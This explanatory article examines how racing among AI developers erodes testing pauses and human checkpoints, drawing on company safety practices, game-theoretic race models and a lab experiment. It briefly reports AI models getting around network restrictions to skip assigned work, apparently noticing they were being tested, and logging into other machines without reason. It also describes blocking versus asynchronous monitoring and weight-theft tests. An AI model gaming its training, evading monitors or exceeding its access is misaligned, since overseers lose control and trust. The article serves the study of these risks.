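# How competition removes pauses and human checkpoints from AI development

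## What are the pauses and human checkpoints in AI development?

A *frontier model* is a model at or near the highest level of capability reached so far, and a *model generation* is one full cycle of designing, training, testing and deploying a new one. The cycle can stop for a *human checkpoint*, when a person must review or approve something before work continues, or for a *testing pause*, when the company tests a new model and holds off on using it for some purpose, such as release or further research. Companies and states competing over AI have reasons to shorten or skip these stops, and AI systems now do much of the work that the stops used to interrupt. The fear is that these systems will end up building their successors with hardly anyone checking.

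Most of what outsiders know about these pauses and checkpoints comes from documents that two American companies, Anthropic (which makes the Claude models) and OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), publish about their own practices. Neither company is a neutral source, but both have described cases where their own tests failed, which is some reason to take their accounts seriously.

### One model generation, in order

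A generation starts with people deciding what to try. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay with internal data on how the company uses its own models, divides the work into engineering (writing code, setting up the computers, overseeing the training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results, picking the next idea). By the company's account, its models can already match or beat skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but lag far behind them at choosing goals. Researchers therefore still pick the problems and judge which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end. In one project from April 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) designed every experiment in a study of whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. A researcher can stop an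 experiment at this stage before it has used any computing power, so stopping here probably wastes less than stopping anywhere else in the cycle.

Engineers work on a shared codebase, and anyone who wants to alter it proposes a change, which a reviewer can send back before it merges. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, so engineers' work has shifted from writing code to directing and reviewing it. This is *AI research automation*, the use of AI systems to do the engineering and research that produce better AI systems. An automated Claude reviewer now checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they merge. Anthropic tested the tool against its own history and found that automated review of every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chat service. Human review has become a bottleneck because there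 is so much more code to read.

Pretraining is the long computation in which a model learns general patterns from a very large body of data. Anthropic pretrained Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, on data from the public web, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, according to the model's system card, the technical report that accompanies a new model. The start of pretraining is a natural place to pause, and Anthropic's leaders decide when to begin. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, postponed the next run from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, and said the company would wait longer if its progress on safety and security fell short.

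Developers can also stop a training run after it has begun, without anyone outside the company having to agree. Engineers save copies of the partly trained model, known as snapshots, and test them during training. Anthropic uses its risk assessments partly to decide whether and how to continue training. Anthropic (2026) amended its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary rulebook for catastrophic risks, in April 2026 to clarify that it can pause development whenever it thinks fit, even when the policy does not require a pause.

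Further training turns the raw model into a usable assistant. Much of it is reinforcement learning: the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training process strengthens whatever scored well. This produces far more transcripts than anyone could read. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand, had an older model summarise them and rate how worrying each one looked, and gave the summaries to several researchers at many points during training. Anthropic found that the model occasionally got around network restrictions and downloaded data that let it skip the assigned work. Attempts turned up in about 0.05% of training episodes and successes in about 0.01%. Researchers who see such behaviour can change the training or halt it, but what they see depends heavily on what another AI model has flagged.

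Next comes *internal deployment*, a company's use of a model inside the company, often before any public release. Staff give the model real coding work on the company's own systems, so it can help build its successor. Anthropic used to allow this as soon as a snapshot of the model had done well enough in the tests that run during training. With Mythos Preview, it added a 24-hour testing period during which only a small group had the model. Specialists in security, alignment (making models pursue the aims people intend) and interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. They replayed a week of real coding requests from inside the company and checked whether the model was deliberately underperforming on tests of dangerous capabilities. Security experts also tried to get it to steal its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained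 model. The team then wrote a single recommendation, research leaders reviewed it, and Anthropic gave staff access on 24 February 2026.

Testing at the gate found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. It also missed the most concerning behaviour Anthropic saw in this model, which the company found only later, in monitored use by staff. Anthropic says this happened because the worst behaviour is rare and tends to need long tasks, a small test group cannot match the variety of real use, and a 24-hour limit led testers to focus on the most blatant failures.

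OpenAI had a similar experience. *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) reported that the company paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after internal monitoring revealed behaviour that earlier tests had missed. It had restored limited access by late July 2026. To check its new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged those they missed to be of low severity. In one of these, the model logged in to other live machines without a good reason. The Anthropic case may show that one day is too short for a gate before internal use. Both cases could also suggest that such gates are a formality and that monitoring is what catches bad behaviour, but this explains the Anthropic case no better. Anthropic decided to keep the gate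 and improve the tests.

Safety testing happens throughout the cycle, but the fullest round comes before release, by which time staff may have been using some version of the model for weeks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, one model with two levels of safeguards, covers whether the model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, how much it could speed up AI research, how well it could attack computer systems, and whether it behaves as intended. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, also tested it. A clean result does not settle everything, since a model may be privately considering whether it is in a test. Anthropic found signs of this in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests of Mythos Preview.

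At this point, insiders have the final say at both Anthropic and OpenAI. At Anthropic, subject experts write up their findings, gather comments from colleagues and send both to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes the final judgment about risk. Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the framework's "High" threshold until safeguards have reduced the risk far enough. At the "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. OpenAI (2026) still called this framework the foundation of its approach in May 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* counts eleven companies besides Anthropic that have adopted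 similar frameworks, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on them.

Release is the final step, and a company can do it gradually. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to only a few partners, for defensive work, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Anthropic's scaling policy did not require this restriction. By the end of November 2026, the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models.

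### What waits, and for whom

How much a check can prevent depends on whether the work waits for it. A *blocking check* stops the next step until the work has passed, while a *non-blocking check* runs as the next step goes ahead. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes a similar distinction among the company's internal safeguards, between "asynchronous monitoring" and "blocking interventions", which include reviews of code changes, sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) and classifiers (programs that can refuse an action). The 24-hour gate on Mythos Preview was a blocking check, and the monitoring that later caught what the gate had missed was mostly non-blocking.

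Non-blocking checks are popular because nobody has to wait for them, but they tend to reveal a harmful action after it has happened. That is tolerable if somebody can undo the harm, but much less so if, for example, a model has copied its weights to a computer outside the company.

A human checkpoint is a blocking check in which a person reviews the work. If a company replaces the reviewer with a program, the work still stops at the same point, but it no longer waits for a person.

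Pauses also differ in what they hold back. A pause before release keeps the model from customers and from people who would misuse it, while the company's own researchers carry on using it. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview in February, for example, and the public heard about it in April. A company could delay a release for months and lose a good deal of revenue without slowing its research much. A pause before internal deployment keeps an untested model away from the company's code and computers and delays its use in developing its successor. A report that a company has "delayed" a model could therefore refer to either kind of pause. By November 2026, Anthropic had also delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model, The Straits Times reported, so it had used both.

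Amodei also wants a narrower stop, a *waiting period*, which is a fixed time after training when nobody may use a new model to make future models more capable. It is part of a wider programme that Amodei (2026) set out in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *Pacing* means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. He also proposed *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors who would work inside an AI company, with access close to that of employees, to confirm that it is keeping its promises.

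### Partial and full recursive self-improvement

*Recursive self-improvement* means AI models helping to build more capable models, which help to build the next. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for legal speed limits to prevent the "full" kind. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei describes a range. At one end are tasks that AI companies have given to their models for years, such as writing code that filters data or making the calculations on their chips more efficient. At the other end, a model builds its successor, which builds its own successor, "all without any human intervention and understanding". Amodei thinks that AI cannot do this yet but may be able to in the near future, and that no company should let it.

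People can continue to intervene in a project after they stop understanding it. For example, a manager could keep approving every step when nobody at the company can follow the work any more, and the checkpoint would still formally exist.

Anthropic describes one intermediate future in which AI does most of the development work while people set the research directions and judge the results, and it thinks things are probably heading there. *Closing the loop* means going further, to agents that build and train new models themselves.

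The term "recursive self-improvement" causes some confusion because people use it for different degrees of AI involvement in building AI. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic used it only for a system that autonomously designs and develops its own successor, and wrote, "We are not there yet". In September 2026 Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry. Both statements can be true, since he meant AI's growing part in building the next generation and the essay meant full autonomy.

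In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities could design still better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion". In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) quotes the passage sceptically and asks what exactly the "self" in self-improvement is. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published the best-known call for a pause, an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense then, because the models were too weak for anyone to learn much about the dangers from them. He now wants a slowdown but still opposes a halt. Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, would pause AI research and development as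 soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement.

### Where competition comes in

A company's *lead* is the calendar time a rival needs to reach the level the leader has now, so each week the leader waits while the rival keeps working shortens the lead by a week. The causal claim is that companies under competition cut the stops that lose them the most time, and that these are the ones that kept people in the loop, since people read and decide more slowly than software does. The result is an *oversight gap*, the difference between the human oversight AI research needs and the oversight it gets. Any step in this argument could fail. A company may accept the delay, as Anthropic did when it put off pretraining. Caution may also attract staff and customers, an effect that Amodei calls a "race to the top" and believes people underestimate. And some of the checks that companies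 remove may never have caught much. But Anthropic concedes that whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead, and that one laboratory stopping alone would achieve much less than several stopping together. It expects that it would slow down or pause if the other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

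## Why would a developer that wants safety still cut its testing?

Suppose two companies have each trained a new model, and each can either finish testing it or skip the tests and deploy it immediately. Both want to avoid causing a disaster, but they may still skip the tests, depending on how the risk compares with what they would gain by getting ahead.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, offers a simple way to put numbers on this. The post is about whether to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) at all, but the arithmetic works for testing too. Say that getting ahead is worth 10 to a company, falling behind costs it 10, and a disaster costs both companies 90, whoever causes it. If both test, neither gains on the other and nothing goes wrong, which counts as 0. If both skip, each has an even chance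 of coming out ahead, so on average only the risk of disaster is left. With a 5% chance that skipping ends in disaster, one company can expect these results:

| | Rival tests | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Company tests** | 0 | −14 |
| **Company skips** | 5 | −4.5 |

The company does better by skipping testing whether its rival tests (5 instead of 0) or skips (−4.5 instead of −14). The rival faces the same choice, so the two are in a *prisoner's dilemma*: both skip and end up with −4.5 each, when they could have had 0 each by testing.

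Now raise the chance of disaster to 20%:

| | Rival tests | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Company tests** | 0 | −26 |
| **Company skips** | −10 | −18 |

Each company would now test if it were sure that its rival would, but skipping tests is still the better choice if the rival skips them. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after hunters who can bring down a stag together but only a rabbit alone.

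The switch happens when the probability of disaster reaches W/(W + D), where W is the value of getting ahead and D is the harm from disaster. Above that point, a developer no longer gains by skipping tests when its rival is careful. The threshold here is 10%. It would be 1% if D were 99 times W, and 50% if the two were equal. The post uses this to answer Hunter Ash, a writer who had argued that mutual restraint can't work unless the odds of doom are well above 50%. The algebra is right, but nobody knows the ratio of D to W, and executives may judge it differently from the rest of the world. As one reader of the post replied, someone who expects advanced AI to end ageing has a lot to gain personally from getting it soon.

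A stag hunt can also end badly. With the 20% figures, a company should test only if it thinks its rival is at least 44% likely to test. At an 11% chance of disaster, just above the point where the game becomes a stag hunt, it would need to be about 90% sure. The post is correct that a bigger loss from falling behind never turns a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma, but a bigger loss does raise the confidence a company needs. If the loss is 30 instead of 10, the 44% threshold rises to 62%.

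Both tables treat the choice as simultaneous and the rival's behaviour as given. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the prisoner's dilemma partly on those grounds: racing makes the other side more likely to race, so a country or company that sprints may be creating the opponent it fears. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can.)

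### Why a worse disaster may not deter anyone

In the right-hand column of the first table, skipping beats testing by 9.5. The difference would still be 9.5 if the disaster were ten times worse, because the company suffers the same disaster whether or not it skips testing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the same behavior in a race to AGI, where competitors deploy early as if the risk did not exist, however large the catastrophe.

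This result holds only if the odds of disaster are the same whether one company skips its tests or both do. That could be true if the only danger comes from the first superintelligent system, because the second would no longer matter. It is less plausible for accidents and misuse, which can happen with any poorly tested model. If each company that skips adds an independent 20% chance of disaster, the chance is 36% when both skip. A company whose rival skips then gets −32.4 by skipping too and −26 by testing, and testing is the better choice whatever the rival does. With independent risks of 5% each, however, skipping is still better. So a company's willingness to test alone depends on how much it thinks skipping would add to the danger.

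### Racing to the precipice

Companies can reduce testing without dropping it entirely, for example by shortening a test from a week to a day or running it on fewer cases. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modelled safety as a matter of degree, and most later work on AI races refers back to it.

In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. Each then chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winner's own level of safety.

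A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the *enmity* between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's safe success is as bad for it as a disaster. The higher μ is, the more the race is decided by skill rather than by cutting corners.

In the first case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. This was a fair description of AI research in 2013, when people knew their budgets and staff but had little idea how hard the problem was. Armstrong and colleagues look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own choice alone. Suppose all teams have chosen the same safety level *s*, and one considers lowering its own by a tiny amount ε.

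Its score goes up by ε, which raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, because the winner's AI works with probability *s*, and the team then gets 1 when it would have got 1 − *e*. So the shortcut gains the team ε*se*/μ. Against this, the team was going to win 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε, a loss of ε/*n*. In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal:

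*se*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*ne*)

If the formula gives more than 1, teams choose complete safety. With μ = 1 and *e* = 1, two competing teams each choose *s* = 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams, each chooses *s* = 0.2, and the risk rises to 80%.

Adding teams affects the incentive to cut safety only by reducing the loss a team expects from doing so. A team with four rivals usually doesn't win, so its own lack of precautions usually makes no difference, but a small shortcut raises its chance of winning by as much as it would with one rival. The teams in this model all dislike disaster equally, and they still cut safety.

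Enmity matters a lot. If it is halved to 0.5, teams in a two-team race choose complete safety, while teams in a five-team race choose *s* = 0.4. The percentages shouldn't be taken as forecasts, since nobody knows how to measure μ or *e* for a real company. The model does show the direction of each effect: danger rises with enmity and usually with the number of teams, and it falls as skill counts for more.

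### When knowing more makes the race more dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the cases where each team knows its own capability and where all the teams know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster at *e* = 1:

| | 2 teams, μ = 1 | 5 teams, μ = 1 | 2 teams, μ = 4 | 5 teams, μ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No team knows any capability** | 50% | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| **Each knows only its own** | 67% | 83% | 8% | 33% |
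| **All know everyone's** | 67% | 83% | 23% | 45% |

Ignorance is the safest case throughout. With two teams and μ = 4, for example, a team that knows nothing expects that the gap in capability, Δ, will probably be too wide for a small shortcut to matter, so it takes every precaution. Once both teams can see the gap, they know when the race is close. The leader then has to lower its safety to *s* = Δ/*e*, the point at which the second team no longer gains by undercutting it. (To overtake, the second team would have to drop its safety to *s* − Δ, which isn't worth doing if *s* − Δ is no more than *s*(1 − *e*), the amount it gets by letting the leader win.) The gap is less than 1 in about 44% of these races, and the leader skimps on safety in all of them. When the teams are nearly level, the leader takes hardly any precautions.

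If teams know only their own capability, weak teams cut safety work because they have no other way to win, while strong teams can be careful and still have a good chance. The most capable team still wins, so the danger is greatest when even the best team is weak. Extra teams usually raise the risk, but at high μ they lower it by making it more likely that at least one team is strong. With μ = 10 and *e* = 1, the risk is about 1.3% for two teams and 0.5% for five. More information also usually raises the risk, but when both μ and enmity are low, it can be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own.

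Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about secrecy. They model two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances at its own steady rate. If a firm can hide its progress for a while before deploying it, restraint becomes harder to sustain, because the firm can build a larger lead before its rival can respond.

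The two models differ in what a team can do with the information. Armstrong's teams choose their level of safety once and can't react later, so all they learn is how tempting a shortcut is. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep watching each other, and they gain little from a sprint that a rival sees at once. Real companies react to each other too, which seems to favour the second model. But they may currently face the worse conditions from both models, because they publish test scores that show how close the race is and use stronger models internally for weeks or months before outsiders hear of them, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

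### Racing towards a prize nobody should want

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models each firm as dividing limited resources between speed and safety, rather than only choosing a level of safety. In this model, as more firms enter, each puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Armstrong and colleagues also find that more competitors increase the risk, but through a different mechanism.

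They also find that a firm can expect to gain from reaching AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, reaching AGI has a negative expected value, but firms race anyway. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, published Dziuda's explanation that a firm that drops out suffers the catastrophe along with everybody else, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. This is the same reasoning as in the right-hand column of the payoff table, with more players. It would also explain how an executive can sincerely warn about AI and spend billions on building it, but so would plain ambition, and we can't tell from the model which explanation is right.

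In this model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but in a market with few firms it can also make the result safer, because they can afford more of both speed and safety. If one company convincingly commits to going slower and investing more in safety, its competitors should slow down too, and everyone may end up better off. The common claim that a company slowing down alone simply hands over its lead is therefore too pessimistic in this model, provided that rivals believe the commitment.

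### When carelessness spreads

The models so far assume that companies work out their best strategy, but companies could also copy whoever is doing well. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models this with evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to imitate more successful ones. It examines which habits take over a population of 100 developers.

Pairs of developers race for a large prize over a number of rounds, earning a little from their products in each round. Safe development costs more and is slower than unsafe development by a factor of *k*. But a developer that is always unsafe has a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out its winnings, and one that is unsafe half the time runs half that risk. Some developers are always safe, some are always unsafe, and the rest start safe and then copy what their opponent did in the previous round.

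If the prize is close, it outweighs the earnings along the way. Two developers share the prize if both are safe or both skip safety. Skipping safety gets them the prize *k* times sooner, but each then loses its share with probability *p*. Developers as a group therefore do better with safety when *k*(1 − *p*) < 1, or *p* > 1 − 1/*k*. If skipping safety makes development 1.5 times as fast, safety is better for the group when *p* is above about 33%.

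Safe habits spread only if the risk is much higher than that. A safe developer gets half the prize against another safe one and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a safe one and half against another unsafe one, again *k* times sooner and with probability 1 − *p*. When these payoffs are added up, safety comes out ahead only if ½ is greater than 1½ × *k*(1 − *p*), or *p* > 1 − 1/(3*k*). For *k* = 1.5, that threshold is 78%.

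When the risk of a setback is between 33% and 78%, the developers would be better off if they were all careful, but imitation makes them careless. In an earlier version of the paper, *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), the always-unsafe strategy made up 81% of the population in the long run at a 75% risk, and vanished at 90%. A bigger speed advantage raises the 33% and 78% thresholds. If skipping safety tripled the pace, they would be 67% and 89%.

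The copying strategy, which is famous for sustaining cooperation in repeated games, fails in a short race. By the time a developer using it retaliates, the unsafe rival is already ahead and the race may be nearly over. In a very long race, steady income matters more than the distant prize, so both the copiers and the always-safe developers do well. Han and colleagues conclude that announcing that AGI is imminent could itself reduce safety, by persuading developers that they are in a short race.

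With more than two teams, the range in which developers race against their common interest gets wider, because at least one team is more likely to be unsafe, and that team wins. In short races, these results are the same whether a setback affects only the careless developer or all the racers.

Han and colleagues call the situation below the 33% threshold an "innovation zone" and warn that regulation there would do harm. This goes too far as advice about real AI, because "social welfare" in their model is the developers' average payoff. A 30% chance of disaster could be a good bet for developers but a terrible one for anyone living nearby. Han and colleagues also list some gaps in the model, including the possibility that the discovery of unsafe work slows development by destroying trust in the technology.

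### What people did in a laboratory race

In July 2026 two researchers reported an experiment that put human players into a version of this game. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired up strangers online and asked each to play a company in a technological race. In every round both players chose Safe, which moved them forward by 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5. They earned this much per round:

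| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player chooses Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, or the two split the prize if they were level. But a winner who had played Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything from the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, reaching 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, if they had played it in every round. Losers always kept their earnings from the rounds.

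Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them, in 172 pairs. They had registered two predictions in advance, and the results supported neither. The first was that people facing a 90% maximum risk would play Safe more often than people facing 60%, but the two groups chose Unsafe at nearly the same rate, 56.4% and 55.8% of the time (a standardised effect size, Cohen's *d*, of −0.03). The second was that a separate gambling task, meant to measure appetite for risk, would predict who played Unsafe, and it didn't.

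A third group, which the researchers added later with a 10% maximum, chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time. The difference from the other two groups was small to moderate (*d* of 0.34 and 0.32) and only just statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. So people responded to risk, but weakly. Two players who always choose Safe for nine rounds, the expected length, earn 59 units each. At the 90% maximum, a player who always chooses Unsafe against a rival who always chooses Safe wins the race but can expect to earn about 12 units. More than half the choices in the 90% group were still Unsafe.

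In regressions that the researchers had not planned beforehand, the odds of playing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so, or 1.8 to 1.9 times as high in fuller versions. Fernández Domingos and Han call this their most robust result, but the supplement includes a result that raises some doubt. The type of regression they had registered in advance allows each pair its own general tendency towards Unsafe. In that regression, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed the usual standard of significance. Some of the apparent imitation may therefore come from pairs in which both people were inclined to play Unsafe anyway. But a pair might have developed that tendency by provoking each other early on, and this regression would hide that effect.

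The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. In one full specification, players who were further behind chose Unsafe more often (p = 0.048), but only if they had just played Safe against a Safe rival. Leaving out each player's first-round choice raises the p-value to 0.113, and a simpler version reverses the sign. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, those further ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. Falling behind plausibly tempts people to take risks, and contests in other fields have shown something similar, but this experiment doesn't establish it.

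These results may not carry over to companies. The sums were tiny and the session took about 20 minutes, whereas an AI company has many rivals, a legal department, a reputation and employees who can resign in protest. A setback in the game hurt only the player who caused it, while AI disasters are so worrying because they could hurt others too. Every participant also had a rival, so without a comparison group playing alone, the experiment cannot show that competition made people less careful. Its most useful finding may be the narrow one that ordinary people with no particular love of risk often choose the unsafe option in a race even when it is likely to lose them money, and that the size of the risk affects their choices less than the theory predicts. Fernández Domingos and Han calculated that the best opening move switches from Unsafe to Safe between the 60% and 90% conditions.

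In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) also had seven AI models play the game, in races with two to five players. A model could often state the rules correctly but still lose track of the score or miscalculate its expected payoff, and rewording the same game could change how it played. Unsafe play didn't rise or fall steadily with the number of players, and the pattern varied by model. These results mostly suggest that researchers shouldn't use language models as stand-ins for company executives yet. They aren't evidence against the prediction that more competitors means less safety.

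### A single winner, shared disasters and costly safety

Nearly all of these models have a finish line and a prize for crossing it first. The AI industry so far looks different, because several companies sell competing AI systems at once and the leader changes. Fudenberg and Koh's model has no finish line. Its two firms care only about profit, which they earn continuously, earning more when their own AI is better and less when their rival's is. While the leading AI is ahead of safety research, there is a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits.

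Even so, the two firms in this model sometimes hold back. Both do better by keeping pace with safety research than by racing when the yearly risk of disaster is higher, roughly, than the extra yearly growth in profits from racing. But they may still race. At low risk, only racing can last. At intermediate risk, either racing or restraint can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other, much as in the stag hunt. At high risk, only restraint can last. Under restraint, a firm that is behind moves as fast as it can until it catches up, while the leader decides how far past the safety threshold to go before it stops and waits.

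Faster safety research and greater patience both make restraint easier. But racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety research moves almost as fast as AI development possibly could. Two firms may race because each expects the other to, even when both could slow down and lose little.

A race can therefore happen without a winner-takes-all prize, though such a prize probably makes it worse. Whether executives believe in the prize may matter most, because a company that expects whoever builds AGI first to win everything will behave like a team in the 2013 model, even if that expectation is wrong.

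Who suffers from a disaster matters just as much. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the pressure to race into impatience, the harm that each developer's hazard does to others, and the contest for the prize. A company without rivals would still be impatient and could still endanger the public. If a company had to pay for all the damage it caused, however, it would have a reason to test regardless of what its competitors did. Most of the models lie between these extremes. In them, a disaster ruins the racers, and no one else's losses count. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if the firms in their model took society's losses into account. Real companies may care about the public more than a pure profit-maximiser would, but they may also expect to survive many accidents that would badly hurt other people.

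Some safety work clearly doesn't slow development, so the assumption that it always does is the one most open to challenge. Automated code review like Anthropic's can save time, since fixing a bug before it causes an outage is usually quicker than fixing it afterwards. A model that fakes its work or breaks into machines it was told to leave alone is also a bad product, so companies have commercial reasons to find such faults, apart from any "race to the top".

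Some safety checks protect outsiders more than they improve the product, such as long tests for rare but catastrophic behaviour, or a wait before a new model starts work on its successor. These checks delay development, and if all goes well they find nothing. A company that wants safety could keep every test that earns back its cost and still cut these, and its rivals would have the same reasons to do so.

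## Why does each pause cost more as AI speeds up research?

A test may take six weeks however fast the rest of a company's research is going, but a rival gets more done in that time if AI is speeding up its work. In most models of AI races, the advantage from skipping safety is fixed. It probably grows as AI takes over more of the research, though there are good reasons to doubt how far this will go.

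### How a lead shrinks

Suppose two companies develop AI at the same speed and one is 12 weeks ahead. If it stops all work for six weeks to test a new model while the other carries on, it loses half its lead.

Now suppose AI has doubled the speed of research at both companies, and the gap between their models is as wide as before. The rival can close that gap in six weeks instead of 12, so the lead is six weeks and the same six-week pause erases it. At four times the original speed, the lead is three weeks, and the company ends the pause three weeks behind.

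If a rival needs *G* weeks to catch up at the old speed, it needs *G*/*s* weeks when it works *s* times as fast, so a company that stops for *P* weeks keeps a lead of *G*/*s* − *P* weeks. If the gap is 12 weeks at the old speed, a company willing to give up half its lead could stop for six weeks at that speed, three weeks at double and a week and a half at quadruple.

Amodei made a similar comparison about Anthropic's delay to its next pretraining run, calling six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). If "a few months" means three, six weeks is nearly half the lead over an American rival, but only about an eighth to a quarter of the lead over a Chinese one. If everyone's research became four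 times as fast and the capability gaps between models stayed the same, the lead over the American rival would shrink to about three weeks and the lead over the Chinese one to between 7 and 13 weeks.

A pause sets a company back this much only if all its work stops. Anthropic continued other research during its delay, and Lifland estimates that this kind of delay postpones dangerous capabilities by days rather than weeks.

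Delay also costs revenue. In a comment quoted by Willison (2026), the policy writer Dean Ball says that companies recover much of the cost of a frontier model in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and profit margins fall. Ball was complaining about government limits on releases, but a voluntary delay uses up the same months. A six-week delay takes up 38% of the best selling time if rivals catch up 16 weeks after the model is ready, and 75% if they catch up in eight weeks.

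### Amdahl's law

*Amdahl's law* comes from computer design. It states that speeding up part of a process helps the whole only as far as the remaining parts allow. Take a model generation of 24 weeks, with six weeks of testing and 18 weeks of everything else, and suppose AI speeds up everything except the testing:

| Speed of other work | Weeks of other work | Weeks including testing | Testing's share | Increase in pace from skipping the test |
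|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Old speed** | 18 | 24 | 25% | 1.3 times |
| **3 times** | 6 | 12 | 50% | 2 times |
| **9 times** | 2 | 8 | 75% | 4 times |

Skipping the test saves six weeks, which is a third of the time needed to build another model at the old speed but enough time to build three at nine times that speed. A company that keeps the test can never produce new generations of models more than four times as fast as it used to, however good its AI becomes, while a rival that drops the test has no such limit.

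AI can also speed up testing. If testing speeds up as much as the rest of development, it still takes a quarter of each generation, and the pressure on a company's lead stops getting worse because a shorter lead only has to cover a shorter pause. Companies can run many automated tests at once, as Anthropic did in its one-day gate for Mythos Preview. It is harder to speed up the people who read the results and decide what to do, or to learn in a day how a model behaves over weeks of real use.

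Human code review is a bottleneck at Anthropic, which the company sees as an example of Amdahl's law. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because more lines don't necessarily mean more useful work, but reviewers still have to read them. Someone who used to spend an hour a day reading colleagues' changes would need eight hours to read eight times as much with the same care. Anthropic has a similar problem outside engineering, where staff working with its models come up with far more ideas and tools than it can pursue.

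Automation could also leave more time for oversight. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that researchers who no longer write code or run experiments could spend more time checking work, and that AI agents leave detailed logs to inspect. They also warn that researchers may use the spare time to make models more capable, and that companies may skip feasible oversight to save money or time. Faster research produces more work to check, so a company could employ more reviewers and still check a smaller share of its work.

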